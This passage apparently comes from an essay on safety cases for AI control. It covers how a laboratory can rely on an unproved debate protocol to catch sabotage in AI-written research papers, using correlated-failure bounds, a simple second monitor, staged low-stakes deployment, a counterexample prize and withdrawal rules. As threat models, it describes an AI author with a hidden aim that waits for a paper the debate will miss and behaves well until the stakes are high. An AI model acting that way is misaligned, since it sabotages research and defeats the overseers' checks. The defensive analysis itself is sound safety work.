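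Shared mistakes often limit how safe a system can be. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mistake that disables both safeguards, the bound in the Sizewell example doubles to 2 in 100,000. Making each safeguard ten times better would still leave the total slightly above 1 in 100,000. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues discuss a related difficulty, which is that an assessor's doubts about the two safeguards may be linked even when the failures are not. The laboratory's doubts could certainly be linked in this way. A 1% doubt about the claim and an independent 1% doubt about the monitor give a joint doubt of 0.01%. But if the laboratory used the same AI predictor to assess both, and there is a 0.5% chance that it was wrong about both for the same reason, the joint doubt is about 0.5%, roughly fifty times as much.

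The laboratory also does not meet the condition about random demands. An author with a hidden aim can wait for a paper on which it knows the debate will fail, so the debate's average failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gives no protection against it. The bound then rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the chance that the simple safeguard has a flaw. The second safeguard should therefore be as simple as possible. A second AI model that reads the papers is useful, but nobody could believe that it has no flaws. A fixed rule that no overnight paper may influence the training of a more capable model comes much closer to that standard, provided that people can enforce it.

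Even an imperfect monitor can be worth more than a proof. Suppose it cuts *h*, the chance that a false claim leads to disaster, from 10% to 1%. A laboratory that is 99% confident in the unproved claim could then rely on it when the possible loss is as high as $500 billion, instead of $50 billion, and a $3 million proof attempt would be worth its cost only if the possible loss were above $65 billion. If the possible loss is $20 billion, the monitor is worth $18 million a year, while the proof attempt is worth about $10 million before its costs. The monitor can also catch sabotage that gets through because of biased judges or faulty training, which a theorem about debate does not cover. Its main drawback is false alarms. If the debate and the monitor each independently reject 5% of good papers, the laboratory loses almost 10% of them.

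### Relying on the claim in stages

The laboratory does not have to risk the full loss at the start. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could start work under less strict requirements, as long as people openly treat this as a decision about acceptable risk and do not overstate the evidence. If the laboratory relies on an unproved claim about debate, it should first use debate where a few failures would do little harm.

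In a summary of the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls a setting low-stakes if the most harm any single decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If one bad paper from the model can do at most $100,000 of damage and the staff retrain the model after every 30 papers, the exposure is $3 million. The definition fails if damage from many papers builds up unnoticed, so the laboratory should reset the datacentre after each paper and look for suspicious patterns across papers. AISI acknowledges that its argument does not hold when the stakes are high, because a model that has behaved well could do great harm with one bad action before retraining corrects it.

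Each stage should then grow longer only gradually, even with a clean record. After 100 papers without a failure, the formula for failure-free running gives even odds that the next 100 will also have none, so a new stage should last no longer than all the earlier ones combined. Raising the stakes requires other evidence, because an author with a hidden aim may behave well until the stakes are high. Littlewood and Strigini add that even ordinary software can be reliable in one setting and unreliable in another, and that nobody could predict its reliability in the second setting from tests in the first.

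The best additional evidence would come from a public challenge with a prize for a counterexample to the exact claim. The laboratory should open the challenge before it leaves the first stage. If the managers are 99% sure of the claim, a prize of $100 million costs at most $1 million on average, because the laboratory pays only if the claim is false. If the possible loss is $20 billion, raising the chance of exposing a false claim by ten percentage points is worth about $2 million. If the managers think the prize is too risky to offer, they are probably less confident in the claim than they say.

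The staff should write down the conditions for withdrawal before the first stage begins. The clearest condition is a valid counterexample to the claim. Littlewood and Rushby say that a single fault destroys the case for a safeguard that was supposed to have none, and that engineers must then replace the whole safeguard. After a counterexample, the laboratory should likewise return at once to the protocol of Li and colleagues instead of patching the rules. A patch can introduce new faults, and the patched claim has no track record, so it should start again from the first stage.

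Some limits on the stakes should apply even before anyone finds a counterexample. If the experts' credence falls below the level the table requires (95% for a possible loss of $10 billion), the laboratory should reduce the stakes until the credence is sufficient again. If an attempted refutation lacks only one lemma, the laboratory should not raise the stakes until someone has found out whether the lemma is true. Each new model should start with low-stakes work, because its debaters may find arguments that the old ones could not.

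The laboratory has to remain able to stop relying on the scheme. It should record which later results depend on each overnight paper, so that it can trace and recheck them, and it should keep enough researchers who can work without the model. It should not use the papers to train a more capable model until the claim has met the standard that applies when withdrawal could not undo the loss. People whose own research does not depend on the scheme should decide whether to withdraw, and they should be able to stop the debates without first proving the claim false.
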